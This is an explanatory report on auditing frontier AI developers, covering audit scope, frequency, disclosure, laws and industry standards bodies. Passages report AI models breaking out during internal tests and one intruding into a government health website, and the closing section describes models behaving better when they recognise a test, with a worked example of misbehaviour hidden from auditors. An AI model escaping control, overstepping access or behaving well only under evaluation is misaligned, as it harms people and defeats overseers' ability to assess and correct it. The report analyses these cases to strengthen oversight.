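An audit can be accurate about everything it covered and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it happens. An auditor may examine the company's best-known model while a riskier one runs internally. Engineers may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe on their own may become dangerous when combined. The company may also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

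The 2026 break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during internal tests, so an audit of released products alone would have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned, and governance records show who could have stopped it.

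A director who can afford only one kind of audit should choose an audit of practices and governance if the worry is that managers are skimping on safety, because tests of the finished model seldom reveal who decided to skimp or why. If the worry is that everyone in the company has honestly misjudged the model, independent tests of it are more useful.

An audit that checks only legal compliance will also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues read California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as not covering harms such as emotional dependence on AI or encouragement of self-harm. These resemble the harms to children that led to Meta's $17.1 billion settlement.

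### How often, and with how much warning

A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who reports to whom, but not models that developers replace or modify every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would also add a review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change daily.

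More frequent audits can also strengthen deterrence. If each yearly audit has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the missing system, a manager who sells after two years faces a 51 per cent chance of being caught, and the penalty needed to deter the manager falls from $510,000 to $300,000. This assumes that the two audits are independent. If the auditor uses the same checklist and misses the gap for the same reason, the second audit adds almost nothing.

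Some audit visits should be unannounced. In Gujarat, plants agreed the dates of ordinary audits in advance, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. The repeat checks were unannounced. An AI developer could give its safety team extra chips in the month of the audit, but an auditor with standing access to computing records could check how many chips the team had in the other eleven months.

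### Who sees the result

Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and the executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a shortened version for the public. Managers should be able to correct factual errors, but the safety committee should receive the draft at the same time as they do. Otherwise it will see only the findings that remain after the corrections. The public version should at least give the level of assurance, what the auditor did not examine, and how many serious problems remain open. Without these details, investors cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, so a manager gains nothing by choosing the thorough one.

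Someone also has to act on the findings. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator did little more than formally review audit reports because it expected them to be wrong. A board can avoid this by deciding in advance what a finding will trigger. For example, a serious unresolved problem could delay the release until the safety committee votes, and a smaller one could delay part of a bonus. The smaller consequences matter because in Gujarat only plants that risked severe penalties cleaned up.

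An audit report may later help someone sue the company, which gives managers a reason to avoid audits. DuPont had the same reason to avoid a health study. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided auditors follow established standards. The protection should not cover a company that learns of a danger from an audit and does nothing, because that would remove the pressure to fix it.

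### Laws on outside audits and evaluations

Governments are only beginning to require independent audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual ones from 2028. A manager who skips the system in December 2026 and sells two years later would face at most one audit before selling.

California legislators considered two bills on AI auditors in their 2025–26 session. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The deadline for passing bills that session was 31 August 2026, so a developer should check the final outcome of each bill before relying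 on it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority, the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether it has complied, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 3 per cent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. A manager who had already sold their shares would bear none of that, but one who still held 0.5 per cent of the company would bear $10 million, so even a 2 per cent chance of the maximum fine would outweigh a $153,000 gain.

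Australia announced similar plans on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into a government health website in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, through a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Under the plans, frontier developers would have to accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. According to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government's AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and a new regulator could punish companies that refused.

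The evaluators would then not depend on the developers for their income. But *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the government had not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the models covered. The government had also not said whether it would limit the use of information that companies disclose in incident reports.

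### Evaluators inside the companies

The White House accord does not specify what its outside auditors must test. Anthropic had already made a more definite promise in September, when Dario Amodei committed to giving third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

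An evaluator who works inside the company every day can notice things a visitor would miss, such as a test plan that shrinks after the release date is announced. The length of this access is similar to that in Brundage and colleagues' third level. But most employees cannot read board papers or see who refused another team's request for chips, so employee-level access may fall well short of the authority to examine anything the evaluator chooses.

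Working closely with a company can also bias an auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others arguing that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An embedded evaluator gets to know the people whose work they judge, and may hope to join them. Fixed terms, a salary that doesn't come from the company and a ban on later employment there would help. A director should ask who can end an evaluator's access. If the chief executive can, the evaluator is in much the same position as any other tester who depends on the company's goodwill.

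### A standards body run by the companies it would judge

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

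李 describes a reported plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety organisation (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though some candidates had not yet been approached.

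Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, and that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the SEC, supervises it. The planned authority would have no such supervisor, and membership would be voluntary, so a developer unhappy with it could leave. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, according to ETV Bharat.

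Accreditation is the most useful and the most worrying of the planned tasks. A common standard would make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified friend as its auditor. But if the three companies control the accreditor, an auditor who embarrasses one of them could lose the right to work for all three. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation and whose standards need final government approval. Their example is the PCAOB, the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

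### Too few auditors who can do the work

All of these plans need people who understand frontier models and do not work for a company that makes them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that have signed should have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but are excused if they search early and cannot find qualified ones.

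A shortage of auditors also makes them harder to discipline. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, a regulator that bars one leaves the other two with more work than they can do. Regulators of financial auditors have worried about this since 2002, when the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, left four large firms. An AI auditor that knows regulators and developers can't do without it has less reason to be careful. Governments could fund training and smaller specialist firms before making audits compulsory, or could begin by requiring audits only of the few developers whose models are most dangerous.

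### When the model or the manager learns the test

An AI model may behave better during an audit than afterwards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to distinguish a test from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that models covertly broke rules less often when they recognised that they were being tested.

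Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of an auditor's tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests and may approve the model. Running more tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in this estimate without correcting it. Brundage and colleagues' second level would let auditors examine the model's inner workings for signs of this behaviour, and check that the model they tested is the one customers receive. Auditors can also study records of real use, much as the researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating tested its cars on the road.

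Managers also learn what auditors look for. If the audit asks whether the company has a monitoring system, a manager can buy one and never assign anyone to read its alerts. If the audit sets a pass mark, staff will stop working on the model once it scores just above the mark, even if the next improvement would cost little. The auditors in Gujarat who reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just under the limit knew which number would satisfy the regulator. An AI auditor should therefore choose its own tests, keep some of them secret and change them between visits. It should also report how far the developer fell below or exceeded the standard, so that investors can tell a bare pass from a thorough job.
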